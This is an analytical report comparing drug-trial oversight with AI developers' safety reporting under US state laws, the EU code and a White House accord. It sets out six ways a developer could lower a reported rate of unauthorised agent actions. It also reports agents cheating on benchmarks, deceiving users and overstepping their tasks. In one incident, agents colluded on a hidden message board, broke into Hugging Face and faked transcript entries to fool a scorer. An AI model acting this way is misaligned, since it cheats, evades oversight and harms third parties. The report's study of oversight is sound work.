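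Independent researchers published a new analysis in 2015. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, they read the original case report forms for 34 per cent of the patients, or about 93 people, and moved some events from labels such as "mood lability" to the more serious "suicidality". They counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-harming behaviour, while the 2001 article had listed five under "emotional lability". They concluded that the trial had shown neither that the drug worked nor that it was safe.

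Instead of a random sample, the team read the forms of patients who had withdrawn from the trial, plus a few others whom the company's own study report showed to have been suicidal. This was a sensible way to find serious events in limited time, but the team could have missed some among the other 182 patients. Recoding also takes judgment, and at least one member, Jureidini, had criticised the trial for years. It therefore matters that other doctors can read the published descriptions, such as the one about the 20 tablets, and decide whether they agree with the new labels.

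Several people had shortened the account of the trial before it reached family doctors. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that a ghostwriter at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the 2001 article from a summary of the final study report. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who prescribed paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved. Each writer could copy the previous version faithfully and still pass on the wrong label.

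Coding hid the suicidal events, and a streamed signal could easily have hidden them too. Software that counted the dictionary terms would have sent the FDA a prompt and accurate count of mood lability. Software that read the doctors' own words might have done better, but only if the people who defined the signal had thought of the many ways a doctor can describe an overdose. The feed would have sent nothing about suicidal behaviour if they had defined no signal for it because nobody expected an antidepressant to cause it.

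Long before 2015, an FDA reviewer found the category "emotional lability" too vague in a table from the company's paediatric trials of paroxetine. FDA staff asked what it covered, and the answer led the agency to examine other antidepressants. It had outside experts at Columbia University reclassify the events in 24 trials. About 4 per cent of young people on antidepressants had shown suicidal thinking or behaviour, against 2 per cent on placebo, and nobody in the trials had died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning for the whole class of drugs. This is probably the best example of a regulator gaining from detailed records.

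### RECORD and the disputed case files

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK), had a reputation for harming the heart. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, recounts that a European regulator asked in 2000 for a long-term trial of heart problems and deaths, which became RECORD. In 2007, before RECORD finished, Nissen and Wolski combined 42 other trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher with rosiglitazone than with the comparison treatments.

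RECORD followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. Half took rosiglitazone with one of two older drugs, and the rest took the two older drugs together. The primary outcome was death or a hospital stay from a heart or circulatory problem. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* gives a hazard ratio of 0.99 for this outcome, meaning that events occurred at almost the same rate in both groups. For heart attacks alone, the ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. The trial therefore could not show whether rosiglitazone raised or lowered the risk of heart attack.

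The combined outcome also hid a known harm. *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease* notes that patients on rosiglitazone had more heart failure in the same trial. Other events in the total offset this increase, so an overseer that received only the combined figure, whether during the trial or at the end, would not have seen it.

A patient with chest pain and a borderline blood test may or may not have had a heart attack, so large trials send such cases to a committee of doctors, who adjudicate, or decide, whether each one meets the trial's definition. In RECORD the patients and their own doctors knew who was taking which drug, which could have influenced which cases the doctors reported and which documents reached the committee. GlaxoSmithKline paid the committee's members or their institutions for their time, according to the disclosure in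 *Effect of the addition of rosiglitazone to metformin or sulfonylureas* (Komajda, Curtis and colleagues). Such payments are common in company trials and are not evidence of bias.

In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, a medical reviewer at the FDA, read case files from the RECORD trial, which contained details missing from its published results, and disputed how the trial had handled some patients. Most of the mistakes he identified favoured rosiglitazone, which was a reasonable cause for alarm. Later that year Europe took the drug off the market and the FDA severely restricted it, though both also had the earlier studies to consider.

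The FDA then asked for the whole trial to be re-evaluated. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the Duke Clinical Research Institute independently re-evaluated the data and confirmed the original findings. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

Careful reading of individual files could mislead reviewers. In RECORD, the committee counted 64 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 56 in the other group. If a reviewer finds 12 that the committee missed, all on rosiglitazone, the ratio rises from 1.14 to 76/56, or 1.36, and the drug looks considerably more dangerous. But if the committee actually missed six in each group, the correct ratio is 70/62, or 1.13, and the errors hardly matter. A reviewer who suspects the drug and knows which patients took it may search their files harder, and so find missed heart attacks only in the rosiglitazone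 group when the committee missed as many in the other.

The better method is to reread every possible event in both groups, using written definitions, without knowing which drug each patient took. This takes far longer than reading a selection. A regulator could still start with a selection, as the FDA did, if it treats the findings as a reason to order the full rereading and not as a new estimate of the drug's risk.

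The dispute over RECORD was about adjudication, and the second reading mostly supported the original classifications. Some doubt remains, because a committee cannot classify a heart attack that no hospital or trial doctor recorded. The heart-attack result was also inconclusive before the dispute, and it remained inconclusive after the second reading confirmed it.

A streamed signal would have had trouble with adjudication too. The feed would lose much of its speed if it waited for a committee to classify each event, but if it sent events straight from the chart, the overseer might react to some cases of chest pain that later turned out not to be heart attacks. A feed could mark its early signals as provisional and correct them later, and the overseer would then need to count how often the corrections went in each direction.

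### What American and European reviewers receive

Reviewers needed different amounts of detail in the three disputes. In VIGOR, the dates of all the heart attacks would have been enough. In Study 329, a reviewer needed the doctors' descriptions. In RECORD, the dispute was about hospital documents and how a committee should have interpreted them.

The FDA has long asked companies for most of this. An application for a new drug normally includes electronic datasets with a row for each visit, test result and adverse event, so the agency's statisticians can repeat the company's analysis or try another. The standard format keeps the trial doctor's wording of an adverse event next to the dictionary term, so a reviewer could search for overdoses that a coder had called something milder. Companies must also send the full case report forms of every patient who died during a trial or left it because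 of an adverse event. This is a form of triggered access, with the trigger set for each patient instead of for the whole trial. The requirement would not cover a patient who had a serious event, recovered and stayed in the trial.

European reviewers have traditionally relied much more on the company's own analysis. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2022) described its assessments as based mainly on clinical summaries and study reports. Companies sometimes supply data on individual patients, but as lists in PDF files, which hinder analysis, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. A reviewer can look up one patient in such a list, but can't easily count the patients who had a second heart attack within a month. *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (Rueckbeil, 2024) points out that the agency's main scientific committee has the legal power to request the structured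 data, but it does not receive them by default.

This means the European agency lacks standing access to the data in practice, even though its committee may ask for anything it considers necessary. A reviewer has to suspect a problem before requesting the data, and that suspicion would have to come mainly from the company's summary.

### Europe's raw-data pilot

In July 2022 the EMA launched a pilot in which companies could volunteer to submit structured data on individual patients. The EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. Of the participants who answered a survey, 83 per cent saw some added value for assessing medicines, and 93 per cent for choosing which trial sites to inspect.

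Participants said that reviewers could answer some of their own questions from the data instead of sending them to the company, which made the assessment faster. They also reported insights that were "not apparent in summarised data". The data helped most with complex applications and with drugs whose benefits and risks were hard to weigh. The report therefore suggests simple descriptive analyses for every application and deeper work for selected ones. It found no evidence that the extra tasks had impaired the assessments, but found that national agencies needed more people skilled in statistical programming and in modelling how drugs act in the body.

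This is encouraging but weak evidence. The companies had volunteered, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer. The survey asked whether access had been useful in at least one of several ways, which is an easy test to pass. The published results also don't compare assessments made with and without the patient data, so they can't show how often the data would have changed a decision.

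The pilot has grown slowly. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) calls it successful and reports that the agency had selected 13 applications by December 2025. The same report covers a separate trial of structured data from animal and laboratory studies, in which companies had sent data with 27 applications and reviewers had analysed only 15 of them.

Europe is nevertheless preparing to make patient-level data routine. Under the European Commission's proposal for new medicines legislation, companies would submit such data with every first application for approval. In a 2024 draft, the Council of the EU said only that national authorities "may, where appropriate" require supporting raw data for the medicines they approve. Parliament gave final approval to the reform on 25 November 2026. The law enters into force on 23 December, and most of it will apply from December 2028, according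 to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

In February, before the vote, the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026) scheduled a move from the voluntary pilot to systematic submission of patient data for medicines approved at European level. It also scheduled a follow-up report on the pilot for the second quarter of 2027. That report would be more useful if it counted the applications in which reviewers changed their conclusion after seeing the patient data, and those in which the data raised a concern that later proved unfounded.

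The EMA plans to collect more detail while the FDA tries reviewing with less. The two plans are not directly opposed, because the FDA is testing live signals during a trial and the EMA wants full data at the end of one.

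## What AI developers report, and how the reported figures could be gamed

A drug company that applies to the FDA sends datasets with a row for every adverse event. AI developers send their overseers far less. As of early December 2026, their main reporting duties come from three US state laws, a European code of practice and a set of promises to the White House. Under most of these, developers provide summaries that they write themselves.

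### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including cybersecurity and the use of outside evaluators, but each developer decides what to write about them and sets its own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous.

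When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

The incident report is the closest of these to a pre-agreed signal, because the law defines which events must be reported, but the definition is narrow. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) unless somebody was killed or hurt. An agent deleting a customer's database would not normally count either. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such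 behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgment first, and the state receives no report if the developer decides that an event falls short.

Earlier drafts of the bill had stricter requirements, including annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later analysis by the California Legislature says that amendments removed assessments of internal models from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

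The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's definitions but is stricter in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours and submit summaries of internal risk every quarter unless the state agrees otherwise. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is far less. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules. That power may matter more than the deadlines if the office uses it to specify figures that every developer must report in the same way.

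Illinois went furthest. Under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted such audits in the California and New York laws too, but failed to get them.

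The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These might include transcripts, if the auditor needs them to judge whether the developer monitors its agents as promised. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state receives only a redacted report.

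The audit also tests only whether a developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, so one that promised little and kept those promises would pass.

### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives an overseer more access to raw records. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models around the time of release. The report includes a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Developers don't have to sign, and Meta refused to when the code came out. But the binding AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and test models itself.

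These samples are valuable, but the developer draws them from tests it runs itself, and they don't show what the model does for customers. The Commission also hasn't relied only on its formal powers. On 1 June 2026 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to the Mythos model, which had launched in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). With access to a model, the Commission can see how it answers the Commission's own questions, but it still needs transcripts to learn what the model has done elsewhere.

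Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), it covers independent audits and protection against models gaining unintended access to computer systems. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several.

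Each company has promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

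The announced commitments do not appear to specify what the auditors may read or who will receive their findings. They are also vague about what the controls should catch. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The companies will have to decide what "unexpected" means when they write their standards in January, and any figure they later report will depend on that decision.

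The federal government also has a voluntary arrangement for reviewing powerful models up to 30 days before release, but has kept its terms confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish them. Until he does, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers see transcripts.

| Arrangement | Who defines the content | Who calculates or writes it | Can the overseer see raw records? |
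|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The law lists topics and defines incidents; the developer sets its own risk thresholds | The developer | The reporting duties give no such right |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, but a state office can add rules | The developer | The reporting duties give no such right |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California | The developer, with an outside audit from 2028 | The auditor can, under the developer's security rules; the state gets a redacted report |
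| EU code of practice | The code lists the contents; the developer sets its own risk levels | The developer, often with outside evaluators | Samples from evaluations, and more on request |
| White House accord | The White House and the companies, in general terms | The companies and the auditors they hire | Not public |

### Six ways to lower one figure

None of these arrangements seems to require a regular count of what agents do wrong. An overseer that wanted one might ask for "confirmed unauthorised actions per million agent runs". This is a sensible figure, and it would probably show if the behaviour of an honest developer's agents suddenly got worse. But a developer could lower it without making its agents any safer.

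A hypothetical developer's agents complete 10 million runs in a quarter, of which 6 million are coding tasks for customers, 3 million are office tasks and 1 million are research tasks inside the company. The agents take 1,200 unauthorised actions, such as using a password they were not given or deleting files without permission. Of these actions, 600 occur in the coding runs, 150 in the office runs and 450 in the internal research runs. A classifier, here a program that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones, catches half the actions in each group. Staff confirm every one it catches, so the developer reports 600 actions in 10 million runs, or 60 per million.

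| What the developer changes | Calculation | Reported rate per million | Unauthorised actions that took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 / 10 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Confirms only actions that caused damage, which is one in three | 200 / 10 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Counts another 20 million very simple runs | 600 / 30 | 20 | 1,200 |
| Leaves out its internal agents | 375 / 9 | 42 | 1,200 |
| Closes the count while half the cases are under review | 300 / 10 | 30 | 1,200 |
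| Uses a classifier that catches one action in five | 240 / 10 | 24 | 1,200 |
| Trains its agents on the kinds of action the classifier recognises | 120 / 10 | 12 | 720 |

Each change could have an innocent explanation. A developer might reasonably say there is nothing worth reporting when an agent tries to open a locked folder and gives up. But the developer could narrow "confirmed" much further by requiring two reviewers to agree, or by requiring proof that the agent knew it lacked permission, which reviewers could seldom find outside the chain of thought.

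The denominator is easy to inflate because a run has no natural size. One developer might count a 40-step repair as one run, while another counts each step as a separate run. If both agents take the same unauthorised action, the second developer's rate is one-fortieth of the first's. Adding simple requests that an agent could hardly get wrong also lowers the rate.

In the example, leaving out internal agents removes the group with the highest rate, 450 unauthorised actions per million runs. Internal agents may well be riskier than the agents customers use, because they can have access to the developer's own code and unreleased models. SB 53 makes it easier to leave internal agents out of public reports, because it counts a model as deployed only once people outside the company can use it. Developers send summaries about internal models to the state confidentially.

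Timing can also lower the reported figure. If staff have reviewed only half the flagged cases when the quarter ends, the developer reports 30 per million. The remaining cases should appear in the next report, but they never will if the form covers only actions that agents took and staff confirmed in the same quarter. A developer that can choose its reporting schedule could also start a risky project just after a reporting date, much as Lehman Brothers arranged its balance sheet around the end of each quarter.

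A more lenient classifier resembles JPMorgan's new risk model, which halved the reported risk of a portfolio that had not changed. The developer could defend the new classifier by saying the old one wasted reviewers' time with false alarms. That might be true, but the overseer would need to know how many real cases each version missed.

Training is the hardest change to judge because it can do some good. Suppose the classifier recognises ten kinds of unauthorised action, and the 600 actions it missed were all of other kinds. If training eliminates four-fifths of the actions of those ten kinds, the reported rate falls by 80 per cent, but the actual number of unauthorised actions falls by only 40 per cent. Alternatively, the agents might learn to do the same things in ways that the classifier doesn't recognise. The developer would still report 12 per million, even though all 1,200 actions took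 place.

The effects of these changes multiply. If the developer combines the narrower definition, the extra runs and the lenient classifier, it confirms 80 actions in 30 million runs and reports 2.7 per million instead of 60, without inventing any numbers. The three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that published its definitions would have a fair defence.

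### What developers have done so far

There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has manipulated a figure it owed to a regulator. This is only weak reassurance, because New York's duties have not begun, Illinois's audits are more than a year away, and California exempts incident reports and internal-risk summaries from its public records law. California's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until 2027.

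The best evidence of selective reporting comes from a public leaderboard with no legal force. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model there and published only their preferred version's score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

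If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received noticeably different scores.

LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, disputed some of the study's figures and replied that any developer was free to submit more versions. A company should choose its best version before a release, and some of the 27 were presumably better than others. But readers did not know how many scores the published one was chosen from, and they could not be sure that it described the product. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that reached second place was an experimental one tuned to please voters, and Meta offered a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer.

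A developer can change a definition, as Anthropic openly did in its risk report of August 2026. The report reworded the threshold at which the company's models would count as a serious danger in making novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people making such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said its models might significantly help relevant people but did not meet the new threshold, so they could well have met the old one.

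The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores others. Thezvi also expects leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously risky but has not crossed one. That may be good judgment, but it means outsiders cannot rely on the threshold itself. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework, so outsiders can object to a new definition, though they cannot stop it.

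The same report also suggests that developers don't always choose the flattering answer. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic also had one of its models review part of the draft with access to internal documents, then published the model's criticisms. One criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave.

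*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) provides laboratory evidence on the worst effect of training. It studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's attempts and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did.

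The run included no safety training, and the researchers had deliberately created the conflict, so the experiment does not show how often a released model would do this. But it suggests that if a developer used the classifier behind a reported figure as a grader in training, the agent might get better at satisfying the classifier without becoming more careful about permission. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low rate in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

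### When an outsider calculates the figure

Several of these problems are less serious if someone other than the developer does the counting. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Gray Swan ran the agents through 25 of its own scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
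|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

No developer could narrow the definition of cheating here, add easy runs or choose the reporting date. Every model faces the same tests, so the comparison is also fairer than one between developers' own figures. The differences are so large that small flaws in the scoring could hardly explain all of them.

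The two Google models also show how much a company-wide figure could depend on which products it includes. The rate would be 8.0 per cent if Google reported only Neon, and 35.4 per cent if it averaged both models equally. There is no sign that Google has reported such a figure to anyone.

Gray Swan's rates cannot replace a count from ordinary use. A cheating rate of 0.8 per cent would be 8,000 per million runs, but scenarios built to reveal cheating presumably give an agent more opportunity to cheat than most customers' tasks do. Outsiders also usually can't test the models that developers keep for themselves. And a public ranking gives developers a reason to train on similar scenarios. Gray Swan could replace the scenarios regularly, but then it would be harder to tell whether a change in a model's score came from the model or the test.

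### Eleven months without an alarm

A signal can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

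A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. An overseer receiving a count of blocked requests would have seen none from these platforms, as if no contractor had asked for anything dangerous. If Anthropic had reported a rate that included the contractors' exchanges, the gap would have made the figure look better by adding 133 million exchanges and no alarms.

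Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, while the gap was open. The report listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections, along with "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions". It rated the risk of Anthropic's models helping to produce known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". But tens of thousands of people, vetted by outside vendors, were using models without the classifiers. Anthropic later wrote that the February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low.

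Anthropic could investigate because the raw transcripts still existed. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

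Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful uses. As Anthropic says, this makes serious harm unlikely, but that conclusion depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 failed to flag, which reading only flagged transcripts cannot show. Anthropic also concluded that other undiscovered gaps had become more likely.

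Anthropic had already learned of a separate problem on the same platforms in April 2026, through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of the tip, but the flaw had been open for several weeks. In another case that thezvi describes, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past records.

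An overseer could have caught the contractor gap by asking what share of Anthropic's traffic the classifiers covered. But Anthropic would have had to calculate total traffic from a separate source, such as its billing or computing records. A total based on the classifiers' own logs would have left out the contractors' traffic and shown complete coverage.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Developers sometimes act on bad results that no outsider could have forced them to reveal. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that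 the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave up a planned release from one of its main product lines, which is good evidence that developers' own measurements can affect their decisions. It had the transcripts behind its test results, so it could check what a poor score meant before deciding. Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, because the scores and the standard the model had to meet do not appear to be public.

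The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The low rate could mean that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem, or that it trained the model on situations similar to Gray Swan's. The public would not have learned much about the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under SB 53, which requires a public report only when a developer releases a model. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally and assessed the risk of doing so, California would be entitled to a confidential summary of that assessment.

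## What raw transcripts of AI agents have revealed

OpenAI could investigate GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results because it had the transcripts behind them. Outsiders seldom see such transcripts, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers read several large collections of them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, did much of the reading. A well-chosen signal could have revealed some of what the researchers found, but far from all of it.

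### Passing scores that agents had not earned

Developers usually summarise an agent's ability as the percentage of benchmark tasks it passes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl, Kirgis and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 21,000 agent runs across nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs. Some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards when booking flights for simulated customers.

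The first behaviour can make a score too high. The second can make a failure look harmless, because an agent that gives up and an agent that charges the wrong card both score zero. The researchers also found in the logs that one program for running agents on a customer-service benchmark contained examples from the benchmark. They stopped using that program's results, although the leak had not been apparent from the scores.

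METR looked for cheating in stronger models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that on the longest tasks, the agent had cheated in at least 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed.

Cheating on this scale can give the weaker of two models the higher score. Suppose one model passes 50 of 100 long tasks but cheats in 16 per cent of those passes, while another passes 45 and never cheats. The first scores higher but has properly completed only 42 tasks. An overseer could ask developers to report the share of passes that a reader accepts as valid, but somebody would have to read the logs to calculate it.

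METR also keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which so far lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. It grades each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. Of the 44, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

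METR picked the incidents that looked most interesting or that somebody had described in enough detail, so these figures are not rates. It chose 18 of the incidents from more than 100 solutions in its own tests that it judged to be cheating. Companies shared two anonymously.

The other 24 came from public documents: three from an OpenAI blog post and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The difference may only mean that Anthropic publishes more, but an overseer that used published incidents as a signal would conclude that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A developer judged this way would soon learn to publish less.

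The transcripts also helped METR judge what the agents were trying to achieve. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. An overseer who saw only a count of unauthorised actions could not tell cheating on a test from an attempt to escape human control.

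METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. METR also found that no agent in the 44 incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the companies had applied it. In July, a much larger incident at OpenAI made the logs harder to trust.

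### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its analysis of the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The article describes the aim as stealing test solutions, as did OpenAI's first account. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible.

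On 26 August, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, which included raw chains of thought, and used AI agents to do most of the reading.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board that others could find. An agent that came across it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

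The transcripts contradict the theft explanation on an important point. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that this fault affects 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing it. They did not simply submit these flags, because they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had taken a shortcut.

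OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the flags would have passed, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how the scorer worked.

The right remedy depends on why the agents cheated. An overseer that accepted the first explanation might have told OpenAI to guard its answer keys more closely, which would have done little about agents that could already produce the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents searched widely for ways to cheat because they had been given impossible tasks. Removing those tasks or properly isolating the agents would therefore probably help more.

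The records also showed how the agents divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs this way. A score for each run would have recorded these as ordinary failures, even though the agents had provided useful information about how to cheat.

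When the attack began, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Their chains of thought show that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset also considered tampering with their transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to deceive the automated scorer, never people. The faked entries were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators found no agent that had erased part of its past record, but they could not rule this out. An overseer that relies on transcripts therefore needs a second record to compare them with, such as network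 logs that agents cannot access.

A few signals defined beforehand could have alerted overseers, such as any connection to an outside system that the task did not require, or any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training from May onwards, and an overseer who knew this could have asked for a count of such messages by July. But no list of signals would have included the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, which explains most of what they did.

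A random sample of 50 transcripts would also have had a good chance of revealing the board. If OpenAI ran 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 4 per cent of them, so the probability that the sample included a transcript from at least one of the 1,200 would be 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. The reader would still have had to notice the messages in a very long log.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, based partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two reports cannot independently confirm each other. OpenAI could also describe events that the outside investigators had not been asked to examine. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI had said in an earlier conference presentation that agents went on to compromise its own infrastructure after that date. The investigators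 give a detailed account of what the agents thought and did during the period they examined, but the public depends on OpenAI to explain how the behaviour arose in training.

### A notebook that nobody read for three days

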